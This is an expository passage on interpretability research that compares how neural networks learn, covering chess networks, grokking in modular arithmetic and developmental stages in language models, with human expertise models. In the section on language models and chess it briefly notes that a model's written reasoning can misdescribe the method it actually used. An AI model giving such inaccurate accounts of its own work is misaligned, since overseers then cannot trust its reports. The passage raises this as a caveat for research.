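Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search program's skill a network could learn to reproduce without searching. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and had the search program Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the player's chance of winning after each legal move in every position. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. The largest transformer had 270 million weights. To choose a move, it rated each legal move and played the one with the highest rating.

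This network reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish used to train it. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it could not have solved most of them by recalling stored answers, as people do after practice in Logan's account.

The network received only the current position, so it could not detect when repeating a position would lead to a draw. In overwhelmingly winning positions, several moves shared the top score, and the network sometimes switched between plans until it lost its winning advantage. To prevent this in games, the team let Stockfish pick the move when the network's top five moves all scored above 99%, so the rating includes a little help from search. A chess master who looked at the network's games said it also made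 occasional tactical mistakes. The team suggests these mistakes as one explanation for its rating of only 2299 against other programs.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that shows how much search still adds. They tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, with and without it:

| Program | Rating using only the network's move probabilities | Rating with 400 search simulations |
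| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 |

Their own largest network scored 2299 in the same tournament. Gaps of 566 and 693 points are large, so a fast network response doesn't replace explicit calculation even after millions of games. But some positions need another kind of assessment. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) gives the example of a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break however long it tries. The paper's network found the only drawing move and correctly evaluated the position as a draw.

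### Look-ahead inside a single pass

When a network plays without search, no outside program examines future moves, but the network might still compute some of them internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in a 15-layer Leela network. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to tell where it stores information about a move.

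Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. The rook move is the third move because each player's turn counts separately. The researchers wanted to know whether Leela's choice of the first move depended on the third.

They altered each position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker network hardly reacted. They then ran the original position through Leela, but replaced the activations on a single square at one layer with those from the altered position. If this made the correct move less likely, the square must have held information that Leela needed. They measured the change in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At the tenth layer, replacing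 the activations on the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The team next examined attention heads, the components that pass information between squares. One head often carried information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. When the team set only this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 18%. Other heads followed the movements of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks. When the team stopped the relevant heads from carrying information out of the third move's landing square,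 the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

A probe that read Leela's activations predicted with 92% accuracy where the third move would land, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The interventions had already shown that Leela uses this information.

These results weaken Stuart Dreyfus's argument from ten-second chess. He inferred from the speed of good play that calculation was not crucial to it, yet Leela answers in one pass and its answer to these puzzles depends on future moves. This doesn't show that grandmasters do the same. It also doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, since the team selected puzzles that were likely to require it. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not say whether Leela compares alternatives.

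In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested Leela on 609 puzzles with more than one promising line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often led Leela to choose the other, as one would expect if it had computed both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to read and seemed close to the limit of how far Leela looks ahead. An attention head that was important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved mattered less in other positions, so Leela does not seem to apply one general search procedure to every position.

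### When the network finds the move and plays another

Leela's look-ahead does not always determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek read off the move that each layer would have chosen if the computation had stopped there. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but Leela's final output was a different one, compared with 23,601 comparable puzzles that Leela solved.

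The look-ahead seemed to work in the failed puzzles too. The team repeated the tests from Jenner and colleagues and saw the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. In 87.3% of the failed puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead. Leela also estimates who will win, and in 97% of these puzzles its estimate was more favorable after the correct move than after the move it played.

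The team suspected that later layers favour safe play too strongly, so they shifted the activations near the end of the network to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the failed puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. A preference for safety probably helps in most games but leads to mistakes in these unusual positions. Training did not directly reward these mistakes, since the search that Leela learns to imitate put an average of 93.1% of its simulations on the correct move when the team ran it on the failed puzzles.

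Leela's failed puzzles are more relevant to judgment than its playing strength is. In those puzzles, Leela had computed an exception to its usual preference for safety, but that learned preference still decided the move. In *Mind over Machine*, by contrast, a master who calculates ahead uses the result to improve on a first intuition.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) describes a simpler failure in a newer Leela network. White could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The researchers traced the error to features that overweighted one pawn's defensive role. This is a single case, but even a beginner could find the checkmate by trying each check in turn.

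### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If a network's fast judgment contains something that experts lack, people might be able to learn it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted previously unnamed concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

The team started from positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each one, they compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. They looked for a direction **v** in the network's activations that separated the two:

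minimize ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v** · **h**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **h**ₜ⁻ at every step t

**h**ₜ⁺ is the activations at step t of the preferred line, and **h**ₜ⁻ is those of a rejected line. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected line at every step. Minimizing ‖**v**‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in **v**, pushes most entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple. For concepts that a good plan avoids, the team reversed the inequality.

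To find which of these directions were useful for teaching, the team trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept and tested it on new ones. Before training, this student network had to choose the same move as the final AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The team then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games explained them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

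The grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried further positions. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often afterwards. In one example, most players would continue attacking on the king's side by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. The researchers suggest that people learn fixed expectations about which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero combines ideas more freely.

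This is encouraging but slight evidence. Four players are too few to tell how much of the improvement came from learning a concept rather than getting used to AlphaZero's style. The team could check this for the student network by also training it on random AlphaZero positions, and the concept examples worked much better. The score also measured agreement with AlphaZero, not games won.

The grandmasters received examples but no rules, which is how an instructor in the Dreyfus stage model teaches aspects such as a weak king's side. Because they were already experts, the study cannot show that beginners could learn this way. But it suggests that knowledge can pass from a network to a person before anyone has put it into words.

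### Language models that have read the manuals

Neither Leela nor Ruoss and colleagues' network was trained on prose about chess. They don't need to work out which moves are legal, because the software around them considers only legal ones. A general language model's training text includes the rules, strategy manuals and records of many games, but the model must produce a legal move by itself.

Ruoss and colleagues included one such model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, in their comparison. Given the record of the game so far, it reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. It scored well below their specialized network, but it solved more puzzles than AlphaZero did using only its move probabilities (56.1%). The team left out GPT-4, a newer and generally more capable model, because Nicholas Carlini had found in 2023 that it struggled to finish games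 without making illegal moves.

Both language models are long out of date, so these results are no guide to how well current ones play. They do show that a model can have the ability to state the rules or the ability to play well without having both. GPT-4 had almost certainly read the rules many times and could explain them, yet it broke them during games, while the specialized network played at grandmaster level but could not explain anything. The network seems to fit the fifth claim of the stage models, that experts cannot state the rules behind what they do. But it is a poor test of that claim because it outputs only ratings for moves, so it could not state any rules whether or not it followed them. A language model that plays well and also explains its moves would be a better test.

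Reading about chess may still help. Ruoss and colleagues note that language models have played better after further training on chess material, including textbooks. But textbooks contain worked positions as well as advice, so the improvement might come more from the positions than from the advice.

Reinforcement learning adds practice with feedback. During this training, the *ChessArena* model's written reasons for its moves changed, but the model may only have started describing its choices differently. Its written reasoning cannot show whether the way it chose moves also changed, because a model's account of its method can differ from the method it used, as can happen when a model explains how it added two numbers.

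## Grokking, where memorized cases come before the rule

The chess studies showed which concepts a network learned and how its fast answers depended on future moves, but none showed a network replacing one way of reaching an answer with another. Researchers have observed this in a much simpler task, arithmetic on a clock face. Small networks trained on it first memorize the answers to their training examples. Much later, they develop a general procedure that also works on new examples. This late generalization is called grokking, and it seems to reverse the order in the stage models, where the general rule comes first.

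### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of an arithmetic table and tested whether they could fill in the rest. They used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, the number after 6 is 0, so 5 + 4 = 2. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicated that 5 follows 4 or that the symbols stood for quantities, so the network could learn about a symbol only from the equations that contained it.

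In the team's most striking example, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It answered the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half before step 100,000, and it needed nearly a million steps to answer those equations almost perfectly. The results at step 10,000 would have suggested that the network could only memorize.

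The delay depended on how much of the table the network was trained on. In a task that involved combining rearrangements of five objects, when networks trained on about 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table lengthened the typical time to generalize by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on the training equations and on new ones rose closer together in time. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorized the training equations but did not generalize within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

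The team also plotted the weights that a successful network used for each number in modular addition. The numbers tended to form a circle, which was a clue to what the network had learned.

### Adding with angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the complete procedure a one-layer transformer used to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network treats each number as an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

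The method is easier to follow with a smaller sum, such as 5 + 4 modulo 7. Seven numbers spaced evenly around a circle are about 51.4° apart, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9°, the position of 2, which is the correct answer.

The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, and combines these using two identities from school trigonometry:

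cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. For 5 and 4, the cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and the sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975, which are the cosine and sine of 102.9°.

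The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise. With only one circle, though, the neighbours of the correct answer also score well. The network therefore repeats the calculation with the numbers arranged differently, by multiplying the angle w by a whole number k, called the frequency, and adds up the scores. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, two frequencies give these scores:

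| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency increases the correct answer's lead over the closest wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60. Additional frequencies matter more modulo 113, because with any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

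To check that the network worked this way, the team removed parts of its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies increased the loss a lot. Removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the network's predictions slightly worse. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that the network's answers depend on these frequencies.

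### Steady change behind a sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished procedure, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that track a circuit forming before behaviour changes. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its output. It falls as the general circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the network's loss on its training sums when only those five frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network can answer from memory, and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

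The two measures divide the training into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training examples.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen sums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

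During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network gradually shifted from memory to calculation, but the ordinary losses on training and unseen sums barely changed. Its accuracy on unseen sums jumped only during cleanup, when training removed the memorized answers that had been interfering with the circuit.

The two different methods that the team identified inside the network are better evidence for a change of kind, the stage models' third claim, than anything in the chess studies. The jump in accuracy would have been a poor guide to this change, since it came thousands of epochs after the new method began to form. The change was also gradual, and the network had both methods for much of the training.

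Nobody could have used these measures during training, because Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished circuit before they could define them. They also say they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### Why training replaces memorized answers

A network that already answers every training example correctly seems to have no reason to change. The usual explanation involves weight decay, a penalty on large weights like the one in AlphaZero's loss. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total loss as

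L = L_prediction + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where L_prediction measures how wrong the predictions are and α sets the strength of the penalty on the weights θ. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. Even when the correct answer already has the highest logit, raising it further makes the network more confident and lowers the first term a little. But higher logits normally require larger weights, which increase the second term.

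Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, the total loss falls as the network shifts from memorizing to generalizing. Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly, or there would be no period of memorization. The team built a simple simulation with both conditions, and the network generalized after a delay. It never generalized when they made the general circuit less efficient, and it generalized without delay when both circuits developed equally fast.

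Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for each extra example, whereas a general circuit already gets new examples right. The team confirmed this by comparing networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, with networks that used the general method. The general circuit should therefore be more efficient above some critical number of examples, and the memorizing circuit below it.

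This led to the surprising prediction that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorizing if it continues training on too few examples. The team took networks that added perfectly and trained them further on a small part of the same data. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining sums fell almost to zero, which the team calls "ungrokking". As the theory also predicted, the drop came at the same amount of data regardless of the strength of the weight decay. The team also thought that networks trained near the critical dataset size might generalize only partly, and at least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, including one that reached 83% accuracy.

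These confirmed predictions are good evidence that efficiency matters, but the explanation is incomplete. Grokking can also happen without weight decay, and Power and colleagues used none in their million-step division run. Varma and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm may also favour efficient circuits. They do not know why general circuits take longer to develop.

The delay is also easy to remove. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the losses on training and unseen sums fell together. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) eliminated the delay on arithmetic-like tasks and produced it on tasks involving images, language and molecules, where it does not normally appear. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023) found grokking even in linear regression, a statistical method that involves no neural network.

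Not every network has to memorize first, therefore, and a network can return to memorizing after it has learned the rule. In the Dreyfus brothers' 1980 table, each change is permanent. Ungrokking is closer to the looser 2021 version, in which performers can move back and forth between stages. The cause is different, however, because an expert falls back when a situation is unfamiliar, while a network ungroks through further training on too few familiar cases.

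### Delayed generalization in pretraining

Language models learn under different conditions. Nanda and colleagues' network trained on the same roughly 3,800 sums thousands of times, whereas a language model sees most of its pretraining text about once. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), language models that see the same data too many times tend to memorize it and generalize less well. There is also no obvious set of unseen examples to test them on, because the training text covers almost everything.

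Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, separated seen from unseen examples in a test of grammar. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For each pair, they searched the training text for the key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", and counted the pair as seen if either version appeared word for word.

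The researchers trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100. They focused on five grammatical patterns, including subject-verb agreement and irregular forms such as "went" and "gone". They trained the 60-million-parameter model three times, and it reached 80% accuracy on the seen pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the unseen ones. The order was generally the same at the other two sizes.

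The two groups differed in size, which alone might have produced a gap. To check, the team randomly reshuffled the pairs 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same, and measured the gap each time. They could make this comparison for 14 combinations of pattern and training run. In 13, the real gap was larger than chance would readily explain (p < 0.05).

Word frequency could also explain that test's result. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model may handle better even without having memorized the phrase. Random reshuffling doesn't control for this because it mixes common and rare words together. The definition of "seen" is also loose, since it includes phrases that first appeared after the model had already reached 80%.

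The result shows that a delay can occur in some grammatical patterns, but not that it is typical of grammar, because the team kept only five of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs. Each set covers one grammatical pattern or variant. The team excluded 19 sets because the models learned them too early and 27 because the models never reached 80%. Other requirements, such as a key phrase shorter than the sentence and enough seen examples, reduced the remaining 21 to six, and the team dropped one of those because it showed no gap. Some of these exclusions were necessary to measure a delay at all.

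The delay was also much shorter than in the arithmetic experiments. For sentences such as "There is soon to be a cat existing", the unseen pairs typically reached 80% at around step 1,100, 400 to 500 steps after the seen ones. In Power and colleagues' division task, the corresponding times differed by a factor of about 1,000. Muckatira and colleagues' models also had not finished fitting their training text, since the loss was still falling. The models may have learned seen and unseen phrases at different speeds, without a separate period of memorization.

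The model shows some signs of a general mechanism. In the "this sketch" pairs, one attention head came to attend much more from the noun to "this", which determines whether the noun should be singular. But unlike Nanda and colleagues, who disabled their frequencies, the team did not disable this head to see whether the model needed it.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE. They treated a passage as memorized once the model's loss on it had become low and stable. They matched groups of passages with similar test questions and compared when the model settled on the passages with when it settled on the questions. In the conference version, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (2026), the gaps between these times range from 120,000 to 485,000 steps for four matched groups in mathematics. Different groups settled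 at different times, and the researchers found no single moment when the whole model switched from memorizing to generalizing.

OLMoE sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, so the team could also compare the routes that different passages took. After the loss on a group of passages had settled, their routes kept becoming more alike, which suggests that the model was reusing the same computations. Route similarity correlated closely with test accuracy. But the comparison used at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will tend to correlate.

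Muckatira and colleagues object that the OLMoE researchers gave each checkpoint extra training before testing it, so it is unclear how much of the result came from pretraining. They also object that the study defined grokking by training loss alone, without setting aside unseen examples for comparison. Li and colleagues themselves note that the loss on a passage can settle before the model has seen it. In that case a low loss reflects generalization from other text, and "memorized" is misleading.

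More basically, the study compares two different tasks. In modular addition, the seen and unseen examples are both sums. In OLMoE, the seen examples are passages in which the model predicts the next token, while the unseen ones are questions to answer. A model could easily learn to predict mathematical text before it could solve mathematical problems, without memorizing anything first.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into how neural networks work internally, reports that researchers have seen grokking almost exclusively in narrow, self-contained tasks, although general-purpose language models have shown similar behaviour. It adds that no study has shown that the numerical findings carry over to large-scale pretraining. The grammar study is the better evidence of the two for a delay in pretraining, but it falls well short of showing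 that language models memorize cases before they learn rules.

### From cases to a rule that nobody taught

A grokking network first memorizes its training examples and later computes answers with a general rule. The order is reversed in the Dreyfus model, where learners start with rules and end with a repertoire of whole situations, and in Logan's theory, where people calculate answers at first and later remember them. The closest psychological account is the 1997 work by Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, whose learners copied worked examples before developing general rules.

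But the network learned its general circuit from examples, whereas the Dreyfus novice begins with a rule from an instructor. An instructor would tell a student to add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. Nobody gave the network that rule, and it found a different one, based on sines and cosines. So grokking doesn't show that instructed rules come late, and it doesn't test the stage models' first claim. A fairer test would compare a network that receives the rule in words with one that receives only examples.

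Grokking does not support the fourth claim, that intuition replaces deliberation. Logan's learners become faster as they come to rely on memory, but this network answers in a single pass, with the same amount of computation, whether it uses memorized cases or calculates. Its change from memorization to calculation is therefore not a change from intuition to deliberation.

The results are more informative about the fifth claim, that experts cannot state the rules behind what they do. Like the specialized chess network, the addition network outputs only scores and cannot state a rule, yet Nanda and colleagues wrote down the rule it follows. A performer's inability to state a rule is therefore weak evidence that they follow none. However, modular addition has an exact rule to find, and many skilled activities may not.

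One of Power and colleagues' mixed operations comes closest to requiring judgment in these experiments. Its answer is x divided by y if y is odd and x minus y if y is even. Networks learned to apply it to unseen pairs, so they can learn a procedure that depends on the case. But the condition is part of a fixed rule, and an arithmetic table has no cases where the rule should be set aside.

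## The order in which small language models learn language

Ordinary text contains many regularities, from how common "the" is to how a verb agrees with a distant subject, whereas a table of modular sums contains one rule to discover. A language model trains on all of these regularities at once, but researchers who tested checkpoints from pretraining have found that models learn them in a fairly repeatable order. Two teams also tried to prevent one step in that order to see whether later abilities depend on it.

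### One small model from start to finish

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed a transformer with about 3 million parameters as it learned to predict text. It had two layers of attention heads. They divided its 50,000 training steps into five stages:

| Training steps | Main change |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 900 | The model learned common pairs of tokens |
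| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some heads came to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to use repetition in the text |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | The team found no major change |

In the first stage, the model predicted the next token from the current one alone. After "United", for example, "States" would be a good guess whatever the sentence was about. The model's predictions came closest to those of a simple table of token pairs around step 900, then diverged from them.

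The team estimated a quantity called the local learning coefficient, λ, at each checkpoint and placed a boundary wherever λ briefly stopped changing, rather than by looking at what the model could do. They then looked for changes in behaviour or structure between the boundaries. λ is defined using all the slightly different settings of the weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the best nearby loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so halving ε halves the volume if λ is 1 but cuts it to an eighth if λ is 3. A low λ means that many small changes to the weights would leave the predictions almost as good, so λ measures how complex the model is.

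They found interpretable changes in four of the five stages, which is decent evidence that the divisions are real. However, they expect the method to detect only large changes, and they could not fully explain why λ fell during the third stage.

### How an induction head works

An induction head completes a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If the text contains A B and later A again, the head makes B more likely. Suppose a story begins "Zadie Korb opened the door" and the next sentence starts with "Zadie". Treating each word as one token, the model arrives at "Korb" in three steps:

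1. When the model first reads "Korb", a previous-token head in the first layer records there that the token before it was "Zadie".
2. At the second "Zadie", an induction head in the next layer looks for a place with that record and finds "Korb".
3. The induction head copies what it found, which raises the probability of "Korb".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads as attention heads that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Such a head cannot be relying on stored phrases. It carries out a general procedure that lets the model learn from the text in front of it without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025),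 Olsson's team studied 34 models, and all those with more than one layer improved abruptly at in-context learning after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

The move from a table of word pairs to an induction head is a change of kind, as the stage models' third claim requires, because the two use different information and different components. The change was less abrupt inside the network than it looked from outside. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the heads that would later form the circuit began to share information during the second stage, before any change was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions. Part of the order also follows from the design of the circuit, because an induction head searches records that a previous-token head must first write.

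### How often the order recurs

Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated the training from different random starting weights, but they present the work as a case study, not a universal sequence. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four training runs of the same small model and found that its internal structure developed in much the same way each time. They also found a structure for handling spaces and line breaks that the earlier analysis had missed, so any list of stages depends on what researchers measure.

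Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They tested 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on one of two collections of text. Some models were transformers, and others used Mamba or RWKV, two designs that carry forward a running summary of the text. They tried to predict the probability each model gave to a word from how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words in the training text, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence.

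In every model, the influence of word frequency rose first, then declined as that of the five-word sequences grew, before both levelled off. When frequency mattered most, the three quantities together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions (on a logarithmic scale). The models differed mainly in timing, with larger ones generally reaching each phase sooner in one family of transformers and later in another. The Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so the evidence from non-transformers covers only early learning. Michaelov and his co-authors conclude that the phases may result mainly from the task of predicting the next word.

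Changing the order of the training text also seems to make little difference to the order in which models learn, although a human instructor would start with easy material. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on the same text in random order or in one of three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same sequence of phases, but the ordering changed how long they spent in each. The difficulty scores were imperfect, and sorting by them also changed when the models read text from each source.

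The order is looser for skills beyond word prediction. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The models learned copying first, followed roughly in order by changing the case of letters, changing word forms and translating. Multistep arithmetic was among the last. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation between their orders averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. But the correlation dropped substantially when the team recorded when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

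Some of the tasks combined two others, such as changing "run" to "running" and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three before both. A strict stage model would not allow these 22 exceptions. The 54 cases that fit are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team had only about 20 checkpoints per model and counted a case as fitting even when the combined task and a part emerged at the same checkpoint.

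### Word forms before word meanings?

In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026), Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues studied an order of learning that resembles school grammar. They measured when the Pythia models and OLMo 3 began to assign higher probabilities to correct word forms than to incorrect ones. For example, they compared the probabilities of "books." and "book." after "I love". The full stop matters because "I love book" could continue with "clubs".

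The Pythia models began to favour the correct forms by about 100 million training tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. At the end of training, they and OLMo 3 assigned the correct form roughly 30 to 35 times the probability of the incorrect one. To track meaning, the researchers compared each word's internal representation at a checkpoint with its representation at the end of training. In Pythia, these representations began to settle well after 1 billion tokens and stabilized only after 100 billion. The researchers conclude that models learn word forms before meanings.

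The measurements don't fully support the conclusion. The study tested word forms through the model's predictions, but tested meaning only by how closely a word's representation resembled its final state. A model could use a word sensibly while the word's representation was still changing. The measure may also partly reflect how long training lasted, because representations settled about a third of the way through training in both models, after about 100 billion of Pythia's 300 billion tokens and about 2 trillion of OLMo 3's 5.9 trillion. The result for word forms is better supported, although OLMo 3's developers released no checkpoints early enough to show when its preference began.

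### Local patterns before sentence structure

It is hard to say why a model learns one pattern before another in real text, because nobody knows all the statistics of real text. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) avoids this problem by using an invented grammar. A sentence starts as one hidden symbol, which expands into two or three others. Each of those expands in turn, and after three rounds the result is a string of 8 to 27 tokens. The transformer received only the tokens and had to predict the last one. The test sentences used only three-way expansions, which allow about 10^16 possible sentences, far too many to memorize.

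Because Parley set the statistics, he could calculate the loss that a model should reach with a given amount of knowledge. If the model uses only the two preceding tokens, it cannot tell whether the last group contains two tokens or three. Its loss should then be about

ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2

where v is the number of symbols at each level and f is the share of possible combinations that the grammar allows. With v = 8 and f = 1/4, this gives 1.21. A model that recognizes the final group as a group of three has only vf = 2 likely candidates to choose between, so its loss should fall to ln 2, or 0.69.

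The transformer's loss leveled off near each of these values in turn, then fell further as it learned two deeper levels of structure. Parley examined one checkpoint from each of the four stages, at 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152 steps. At each stage, probes could recover the hidden symbol that the new predictions required. Early in training, only the first few layers were useful. Later, the middle layers represented the most abstract structure, and the second half of the network used it to refine the prediction.

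This supports both an orderly sequence and a change in how the network computes its answer. However, Parley built the layers into this world, and he leaves open exactly how much data each stage needs.

### What happens when a stage is suppressed

One ability may always appear before another even if the later one does not depend on it. To test for dependence, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, interfered with the training of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words using the text on both sides. BERT's loss normally drops steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads begin to link words that are grammatically related. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head might connect "nests" to "ugly" and another connect it to "builds". Soon afterwards, the model improves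 sharply on BLiMP, the sentence pairs that Muckatira and colleagues also used.

To control these links, Chen's team added a term to the loss:

L = L_prediction + β Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers every pair of grammatically related words i and j, and γ is the strongest attention that any head pays between them. A positive β penalizes such attention and a negative β rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

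| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | Score on other language tasks (GLUE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |

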